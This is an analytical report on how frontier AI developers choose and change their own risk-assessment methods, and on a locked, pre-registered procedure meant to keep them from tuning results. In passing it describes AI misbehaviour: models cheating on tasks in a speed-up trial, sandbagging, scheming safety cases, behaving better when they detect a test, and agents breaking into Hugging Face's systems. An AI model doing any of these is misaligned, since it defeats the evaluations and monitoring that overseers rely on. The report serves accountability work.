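Repeating a small test makes a clean result easier to get. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of giving no harmful responses in a test of 100 prompts. If the team runs three such tests with fresh prompts and reports only the best, the chance of a clean result rises to 75%. With 300 prompts per test, the chance is 5% for one test and 14% for the best of three. Fixing the number of prompts and publishing every run would remove this advantage.

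The rates a team chooses to compare can determine whether a harmful answer counts for or against the model. Kaur considers a test in which one of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer. If the team compares rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, because even the lower rate would normally produce two or three harmful answers. If the team compares 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result raises the odds of the higher rate by about half. A team that chose the two rates after the test could present the result as evidence for or against the model.

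A better method of drawing out harmful behaviour can provide more evidence than thousands of extra prompts. Kaur gives an example, with invented numbers, of a method that succeeds 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is acceptable. One failure of this method is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean answers in an ordinary test that has to distinguish rates of harmful answers of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. But someone has to establish the method's success rates first, because a method that works equally well on both kinds of model gives no information when it fails.

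These limits apply only to the harm rate under one procedure and one scoring rule. If the test prompts are clumsier than a real attacker's, even 300,000 clean answers may be weak evidence of the attacker's chances. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, and more trials of the same kind would not correct for that.

### Experts who disagree about what a score means

A test score becomes a risk estimate only when someone judges how much the ability would help a criminal. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malicious software with an AI model's help. The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI, then showed them five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For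 each exercise, the experts estimated what the chance would be if that were the hardest one the model could solve.

The experts worked in two groups. For the last exercise, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other group both gave 38%. A company that hired only the second group would get an estimate about half as high as if it had hired only the first.

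Some of the disagreement came from details that the question left undefined. The experts asked how good the victim's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise reliably or only once. After discussion, one expert's estimate for the easiest exercise fell from 75% to 30%, within five points of all the others. A convention could define these details and set criteria for excluding experts. Murray and colleagues decided after the workshop to exclude two people who had misread the question.

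The two groups also disagreed about facts, which a clearer question would not resolve. The first thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The second thought the exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real malicious software, which involves many connected problems. With so few people, the gap between the groups may partly reflect how members of each influenced one another.

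A larger study by the same research organisation, SaferAI, covered a whole attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine experts estimated how AI would change the risk of ransom attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that each step would succeed. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew with the assumed ability of the AI, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable models.

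*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the fixed procedure its researchers followed. Experts first make their estimates alone, and the same experts estimate every part of the model. The calculation then takes all its values from one expert at a time, so an analyst cannot combine the lowest figure for each factor from different experts. The procedure does not fix the choice of experts. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed.

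They also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the role of five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. A developer could justify using simulated experts because they cost less, and would also get a lower risk estimate.

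The choice of average also affects the result. A few very high values pulled the mean of the human experts' distribution above at least three quarters of the results, so a developer could report a much lower figure by using the median, without changing any estimates. A convention can specify both the source of the estimates and which average to use, but Murray and colleagues still advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

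It is uncertain what the hacking exercises mean, so more direct evidence is needed. Murray and colleagues suggest trials that measure how much better people perform a realistic task with an AI model's help. If the model barely raised the success rate of people with limited skills, the experts who estimated 70% would have reason to lower their figure.

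## Case reports: how frontier AI developers have set and changed their own methods

Experiments can measure how far a developer could move a result by choosing its method, but finding out which methods developers have actually changed, and when, requires comparing dated versions of their policies. A change shortly before a launch may mean that the company tuned its rules to suit the model, or that staff learned something when they had to apply the rules in detail. The documents usually give the wording, the date and the company's reason, but rarely enough information to tell which explanation is right.

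Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page with every version of its policy and a log of changes, so outsiders can easily see what changed. A company without such a log could change its rules more often and attract less criticism.

### What Anthropic fixes and who decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets four capability thresholds in advance. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth concerns AI systems that could automate research. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report must also disclose important departures from the safeguards described in the previous one.

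Anthropic's policy does not specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company says it cannot yet give detailed advance notice of them. Its staff choose the evaluations, interpret the results and write an argument about the remaining risk.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create similar risks.

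The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The officer also decides what unclear wording means. So the people who would have to delay a launch under a rule can propose changing it, but they cannot adopt the change alone.

Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company.

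### Why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, specified tests in advance, required them every three months, set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and called for a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the specified tests with a written case that the model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

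With the new version, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the old one. It had found four shortfalls.

| Shortfall | Response |
|---|---|
| Finished the latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | Clarified the wording |
| Left out basic techniques in some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
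| Did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer | Replaced the buffer with informal forecasts |

In three of the four cases, the company responded at least partly by rewriting the rule it had broken or might have broken. We would expect this from a company that tunes its rules, but such a company would have little reason to publish a list of these cases. The explanations are also plausible. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. But by changing the rule, it gave up a check that outsiders could apply without trusting its judgement. Anyone can tell whether a test was three days late, but people can disagree about whether a model is "far enough from the threshold".

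### A security standard narrowed eight days before a launch

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* about theft by its own employees. Version 2.1, from 31 March, required the company to guard against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 (2025) required protection only against "basic" insider risk. On 22 May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard.

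The new footnote separated "sophisticated" insiders, whom the standard did not cover, from other insiders by their access. Employees counted as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights or could request it temporarily, so an ordinary engineer with no special skill at theft could qualify. The footnote did not give the number of employees in each group, so readers could not tell how much protection the company had removed.

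Anthropic called the revision minor, and in its log it gives a reason for each kind of danger. The threshold for biological weapons concerns many people gaining access to an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen if someone bypasses the filters than if an employee steals the weights. The dangers from automated AI research mostly do not depend on theft.

The argument about biological weapons has some merit, but the standard still covered theft by criminal hackers and terrorist organisations. An employee selling the weights to one of these groups would be a concern for the same reason as the group stealing them. The company also didn't cite anything it had learned since publishing the previous version in March, so it could have made the same argument then.

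Failing to meet the ASL-3 standard under the old wording could have had serious consequences for Anthropic. The policy required a company that could not meet the standard at once to find interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it couldn't, it had to withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete the weights. But the public record does not show that Anthropic would have failed the March standard, and if it already met that standard, the change gave it no advantage at the launch. A dated internal assessment against the March wording would help settle the question.

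In the same launch, Anthropic also acted against its short-term interest by applying the ASL-3 standard before it was sure that Opus 4 needed it. According to Anthropic's report on activating the standard, the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy required the company to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, and this rule seems to have worked even though the result was uncertain.

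Anthropic had loosened another commitment in March, when version 2.1 of its policy dropped the original promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The company said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. When it launched Opus 4 seven weeks later, the policy specified higher capability thresholds for weapons and AI research but left most of the safeguards they would require for a future update.

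### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. By early 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

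METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report on that point.

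Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with employees who had given low estimates. If some employees overestimated the model's capabilities because they misread the question, and others underestimated them for the same reason, contacting only those with high estimates would correct the overestimates and leave the underestimates, which favoured the company. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it warned that employees may find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than in a survey.

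The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and employees read at the start that the company would use the results to rule that level in or out. The table with the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, because software developers in its own experiments had misjudged how much AI helped them.

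METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. METR used the label "critical" only for problems that made it reject the report's main conclusion. Evidence from outside the report made the survey's flaws less important to that conclusion, so the labels "significant" and "minor" may make the survey look better than it was.

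The review ran from 6 March to 27 April and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to let a developer remove sensitive information but not block the whole review. In its July policy, Anthropic promises reviewers that they may publish anything except confidential information.

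### A new research threshold and the end of a promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It admitted that ruling out this capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite that based the threshold on the overall pace of AI progress, such as two years of progress in one year. A model that could replace one junior researcher might be far from meeting the new threshold.

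Anthropic replaced the threshold just as it was becoming hard to stay below, which looks convenient, but the company kept most of the work that crossing the old threshold would have triggered. Crossing it would mainly have required ASL-3 security and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write such reports for every clearly more capable model, and the new policy makes regular reports compulsory.

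Version 3.0 also changed what happens when safeguards are not ready. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic was to pause training until that security was in place. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally.

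The company now promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one over the threshold for automating AI research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause in other cases.

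Anthropic explains that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet, so the change does not look like a response to one failed assessment, though it removes a rule that could have stopped a future model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, accepts that honesty about limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. It warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

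OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. A rule like this is set in advance, but to apply it the developer has to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, and it benefits if it finds them weak. If each company takes the least protected rival as its reference point, all of them can lower their standards without breaking a rule.

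### Five months of further revisions

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. The changes did not all go in one direction.

| Effective date | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Clearer definition of the research threshold | Small |
| 29 April | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | More outside control |
| 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Depends on the model |
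| 8 July | Steady overall progress no longer counts as crossing the research threshold | Harder to cross |
| 8 July | Full report goes to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Less internal scrutiny |
| 8 July | Company must disclose that it has removed information from a public report | More openness |

Anthropic's weapons threshold has changed a great deal since 2025. Then, a model crossed it if it could "substantially uplift" a state weapons programme with moderate resources and its own experts. Now, a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon. A model that made existing experts twice as fast might cross the 2025 threshold but not the current one. Anthropic says it made the May revision because the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind.

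A numerical example shows the effect of the July change to the research threshold. Suppose AI capabilities had never improved by more than 10 points a year before AI began to help with the research. Human-led progress then slows to 5 points a year, and AI systems add another 5. The total of 10 is double the rate expected without AI, but under version 3.4, progress must also be at least double the fastest earlier rate, so the threshold would be 20 points a year.

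Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and argues that if two trends have offset each other so far, they may well keep doing so. That is a reasonable way to define the danger. But the threshold also determines when the company must get an outside review and when its promises to delay apply, so making it harder to cross postpones both.

Anthropic changed the threshold in July, within the period covered by its next risk report (February to July), which it published 37 days after the change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's blog post, notes that Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. Readers could judge the effect of the change if Anthropic assessed its models under both the old and new wordings, as a Dutch consultancy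 did with chemical plants when the compulsory software changed.

### Conclusions that went against the developer

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk very low, but not fully negligible. A later report used nearly the same words, and a subsequent assessment called the risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

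The company also disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it then raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The gap was an error rather than tuning, and nobody outside the company had forced it to look. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was at first sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he concludes that Anthropic revealed a lot it could have kept to itself, provided that it did not leave out the worst.

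These disclosures are some evidence that Anthropic does not always choose the most flattering conclusion. They are weaker evidence of how it behaves when a conclusion would stop a launch, because the policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, and a change in rating from "very low" to "low" triggers no automatic action. An unchanged rating would also have been hard to defend after serious incidents. Axios reports that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, but was not slowing development in general.

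OpenAI's conclusions in 2026 had more direct consequences. It designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, and later shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice than changing a word in a report, so it is stronger evidence that an internal assessment can stop a launch. It doesn't show that the method was fixed beforehand. Managers who can decide how to judge the evidence after seeing it can choose to be cautious, but they or their successors can choose differently under more pressure.

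Anthropic's pilot report also shows that a developer can set a cutoff date for its evidence. Anthropic (2025) based the assessment largely on the situation up to 20 August 2025, when it sent a draft to an internal review team and to METR. It later edited the text in response to their reviews, aiming to clarify the situation as of that date rather than to add new safeguards. Both sets of reviewers saw passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic published their reviews with the report.

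### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's framework fixes "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, with alert thresholds below them. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the corresponding critical level. Researchers at the company also published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend).

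They argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, such as knowing how its developer monitors it. They tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it did not have what it would need to cause such harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed this argument using the Assurance 2.0 method. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its logic, worked out their own routes to severe harm, looked for counterexamples and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three opposing cases: one against relying on the tests, one against relying on human oversight and one against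 relying on evidence about the product alone. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The company could have filled several of the gaps before testing. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It did not specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research group or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

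They also disputed the central claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither case required concealment, because the faulty software had access to an important system and ordinary controls failed.

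CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition. Both incidents were also accidents. They show that one unnoticed change can cause great damage, and a scheming model might need only enough stealth to get one such change accepted.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not as stealthy as the best humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the same claim about real use. The results for situational awareness were similar. One reason for the weak support was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers gave their verdicts in words because they considered numbers too subjective. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence did not find the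 output directly useful.

To counter the developer's bias, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, so we should expect them to find faults. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which it may not have been meant to meet. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

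Their main advice on process is that reviewers should form their own view before they read the developer's. Reviewers should list the routes to harm, judge how serious the danger is and identify the weakest parts of the argument, first individually and then as a group. The developer should provide a definition of the harm, a description of the system and where it will be used, and the results that would invalidate the safety case. The last item matters because the case relies on the system lacking certain abilities, and developers are actively improving some of them, including situational awareness.

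The review took about four person-months. A developer three weeks from a launch could not wait for a similar review unless it began while the model was still in training. The reviewers spent part of their time working out what the company might have meant. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing definitions.

### Twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria from other high-risk industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 51%.

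| Area | Best practice on every criterion | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks, including risk models | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% |

The lowest ceiling is for analysis and evaluation, where companies define how much risk they will accept and which measurements would show they have exceeded it. Every company scored below 25% on defining the acceptable level of risk. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

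Independent checks on these judgements were also rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a position similar to a chief risk officer. Most companies therefore had neither a developed method of risk modelling for outsiders to validate nor much of a process for them to do it.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a lower standard. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who could make or veto the decision. Almost any conduct is consistent with such wording, so even a complete record of what a company did would not show whether it had followed its rules.

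The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers work for SaferAI, whose staff helped develop the risk-management framework they scored companies against. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any individual score.

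## How a developer's internal risk assessment could be locked

The developers in the previous section largely wrote their own rules, chose their own tests and judged their own results. A stricter procedure would give some of those jobs to other people and put all of them in a fixed order, so that nobody could choose a method after seeing the result it gave. Other fields already use most parts of this procedure, but no frontier developer appears to have followed all of it.

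### Eight steps

1. A regulator or standards body writes conventions for all developers. For example, developers might have to measure a model's help against no AI at all instead of against last year's model, and report how many different tasks they used.
2. An outside panel supplies the numbers that tests cannot, such as how many criminal groups would attempt an attack. The developer neither picks nor pays the panel, which publishes its values before the developer has any results.
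3. The developer writes a plan for the particular model and deposits it with a registry before testing. The plan names the tests, the number of attempts, the grounds for excluding data and the result that would count as crossing the threshold.
4. The developer freezes the model version, the harness and the test set, and sends the registry a digital fingerprint of each.
5. The developer runs the tests the planned number of times. Software records every run, including those that crash or that someone stops early.
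6. Staff enter each departure from the plan in a deviation log, with the result both with and without the change.
7. An outside team recalculates the result from the raw records and repeats a sample of the tests.
8. The developer publishes the plan, the result, the log and the outside team's findings, leaving out only what would help an attacker. The outside team sees the full version and reports whether the omissions affect the conclusion.

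Managers would still decide whether to release a model. But if they released one that had crossed a threshold, they would have to defend that decision openly, because they could no longer adjust the test.

The first two steps might happen once a year and serve many models. The third, depositing the plan, should happen before staff start using the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If a team deposits its plan only in the week before launch, it will already know the model well and will be too late to assess the risk of using the model inside the company.

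### Proving that a confidential plan has not changed

A developer may have good reason to keep its plan secret, since a detailed plan for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. The developer can still commit to the plan by publishing a cryptographic hash of it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files that share a string. A computer that tried a trillion files a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in 10^20 of finding such a pair.

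The developer adds a long random number to the end of its plan, calculates the file's hash and sends only the hash to the registry, which publishes it with the date. After the tests, the developer gives the original file to the outside team, which calculates the hash again. If someone has changed the limit in the plan from 2.0 to 2.5, the two hashes will not match.

Without the random number, outsiders who knew the whole text of the plan except for the limit could work out the limit by guessing. If it had to be one of 40 values, they could hash all 40 versions of the plan and see which matched the published string. They cannot do this if they also have to guess a long random number.

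A matching hash proves that this file existed on that date, but not that it was the developer's only plan. A developer could write one plan with a limit of 2.0 and another with a limit of 2.5, publish both hashes in different places and later reveal whichever plan suited the result. The unused hash would look like random characters to anyone who had not seen the files. If a plan contains five choices with two options each, 32 plans would cover every combination.

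Only a rule about registration can close this gap. The regulator could recognise a single registry, allow one plan per model and ignore hashes published anywhere else. The registry could also require developers to reveal every plan by a fixed date, and treat any plan they don't reveal as if it had given the worst result.

A hash also doesn't show whether the team had already run the tests privately. Detecting that requires complete computer logs or an outsider who can see what happens inside the company.

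Hashes can also show whether the frozen inputs have changed. If the released model has the same hash as the tested one, their weights are identical. Any further training changes the hash, so the conventions would have to specify which changes to the model require a new test.

### A plan for a research speed-up threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that would make AI research as a whole at least 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The numbers in this example are invented.

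The developer runs a randomised trial to measure how much the model helps its staff, rather than asking them, because METR found that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them. Engineers do real tasks from the company's list of pending work, some with the model and some without any AI.

The trial measures the speed-up on individual tasks, not on research as a whole. If tasks of this kind take up a share *f* of research time, and the model makes them *s* times as fast, then:

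**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)**

The rest of the time, such as waiting for experiments to run, stays the same. The outside panel sets *f* at two-thirds. The overall speed-up then reaches 1.5 when *s* is 2, so the model crosses the threshold if it doubles the speed of the tasks. If the developer could set *f* itself and chose one half, the model would not cross the threshold until it tripled the speed of the tasks.

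| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average time without AI divided by average time with the model, until a reviewer accepts the work |
| Number of trials | 200 different tasks, 100 of them assigned at random to engineers who use the model |
| Cheating | If the model fakes a result or breaks a task's rules, the clock runs until the engineer has honest work to submit |
| Exclusions | Only tasks that the company cancels for unrelated reasons, as judged by someone who does not know which group they were in |
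| Below the threshold | The whole 95% interval for *s* is under 2 |
| Over the threshold | The whole interval is 2 or more |
| Ambiguous | The interval extends to both sides of 2. Run 200 more tasks, once, and combine the results. If the interval still extends to both sides, treat the model as over the threshold |

The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very long tasks. If the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.8, and each group has *n* tasks, the interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/*n*)) to the estimate multiplied by it. This factor is about 1.25 for the first 200 tasks and 1.17 for all 400.

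The first batch gives an *s* of 1.8, with an interval from 1.44 to 2.25. Without a plan, the developer could truthfully report that its best estimate was under the limit, but the plan requires it to run the second batch. The 400 tasks together give an estimate of 1.65 and an interval from 1.41 to 1.93, so the model is below the threshold.

The result depends on the rule for cheating, so someone could have put the model on either side of the threshold by choosing that rule. The model cheated on 12 of its 200 tasks, and each shortcut took a tenth of the time that honest work did. If the clock had stopped at the shortcut, the estimate would have been 1.89, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.22, and the developer would have had to treat the model as over the threshold.

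A server fault, which the plan did not cover, also slowed 15 of the tasks done with the model. The estimate in the deviation log is 1.65 with those tasks and 1.68 without them. The whole interval is below 2 either way, so nobody has to choose between the two versions. If they had led to different conclusions, the outside team would have had to choose, unless the plan had already specified the more cautious version.

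Looking at the data twice raises the chance of wrongly clearing the model. If *s* is really 2, that chance is 2.5% with one batch and about 4% with the option of a second. A slightly wider interval would correct for this. The rule also often fails to clear models just below the limit. A model with a true *s* of 1.5 would pass about 95% of the time, but one with a true *s* of 1.8 would pass less than a third of the time. The developer could reduce this problem by paying for more tasks.

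If tasks take eight hours on average without AI, 40 engineers could finish the first batch in less than a working week. But fixing the plan in advance would not remove two biases. The engineers know whether they are using the model, so those who want an early launch could work slowly with it to make it look less helpful. Others may be out of practice at working without AI, which would make the model look more helpful than it is.

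### Proposals from researchers and industry

The STREAM reporting standard already covers part of the third step. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge include the exact model version, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

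One criterion is whether the developer states what evidence could have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. A developer that admitted it had registered nothing would also meet the literal wording of this requirement. Developers may change an interpretation after registering it if they acknowledge the change.

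McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a registered rule. An invented developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more sets of questions.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
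- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

This is much more specific than most published thresholds, but it leaves room for tuning. The developer decides what counts as "major" and may choose the experts. The rule could also miss a serious danger, because a model that raised novices' success by 60 points and whose safeguards failed against every attack would meet only two of its conditions.

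STREAM covers the quality of reports, not the quality of the tests. It also doesn't show how often developers register their plans, because *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored published reports against the first five of STREAM's six categories, and the question about registration is in the sixth.

Outsiders working inside the company could check things that a registry cannot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators similar access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own employees have. It describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another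 AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the removals affected their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. The recommendations focus on how developers monitor and restrict their own AI agents and on whether models pursue unintended goals. With this access, evaluators could also look for unreported tests and second plans, if their terms allowed it.

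To prevent expert shopping, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from looking for a favourable auditor. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, described as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

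They also want auditors to choose their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. This takes the choice of method away from the developer but gives the auditor freedom it could use to please a client. An auditor could deposit its own plan before starting and label later additions.

Developers themselves are more cautious. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three uses of outsiders: to confirm the developer's work, to test the model by other methods, and to supply missing expertise. It suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which would suit the seventh step. It also says that outsiders can improve a method most if they review it early. But under its approach, developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and outside assessments do not replace internal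 ones. A developer that can decide whether to have a result checked after seeing it has another way to tune the assessment.

### What four sets of rules require

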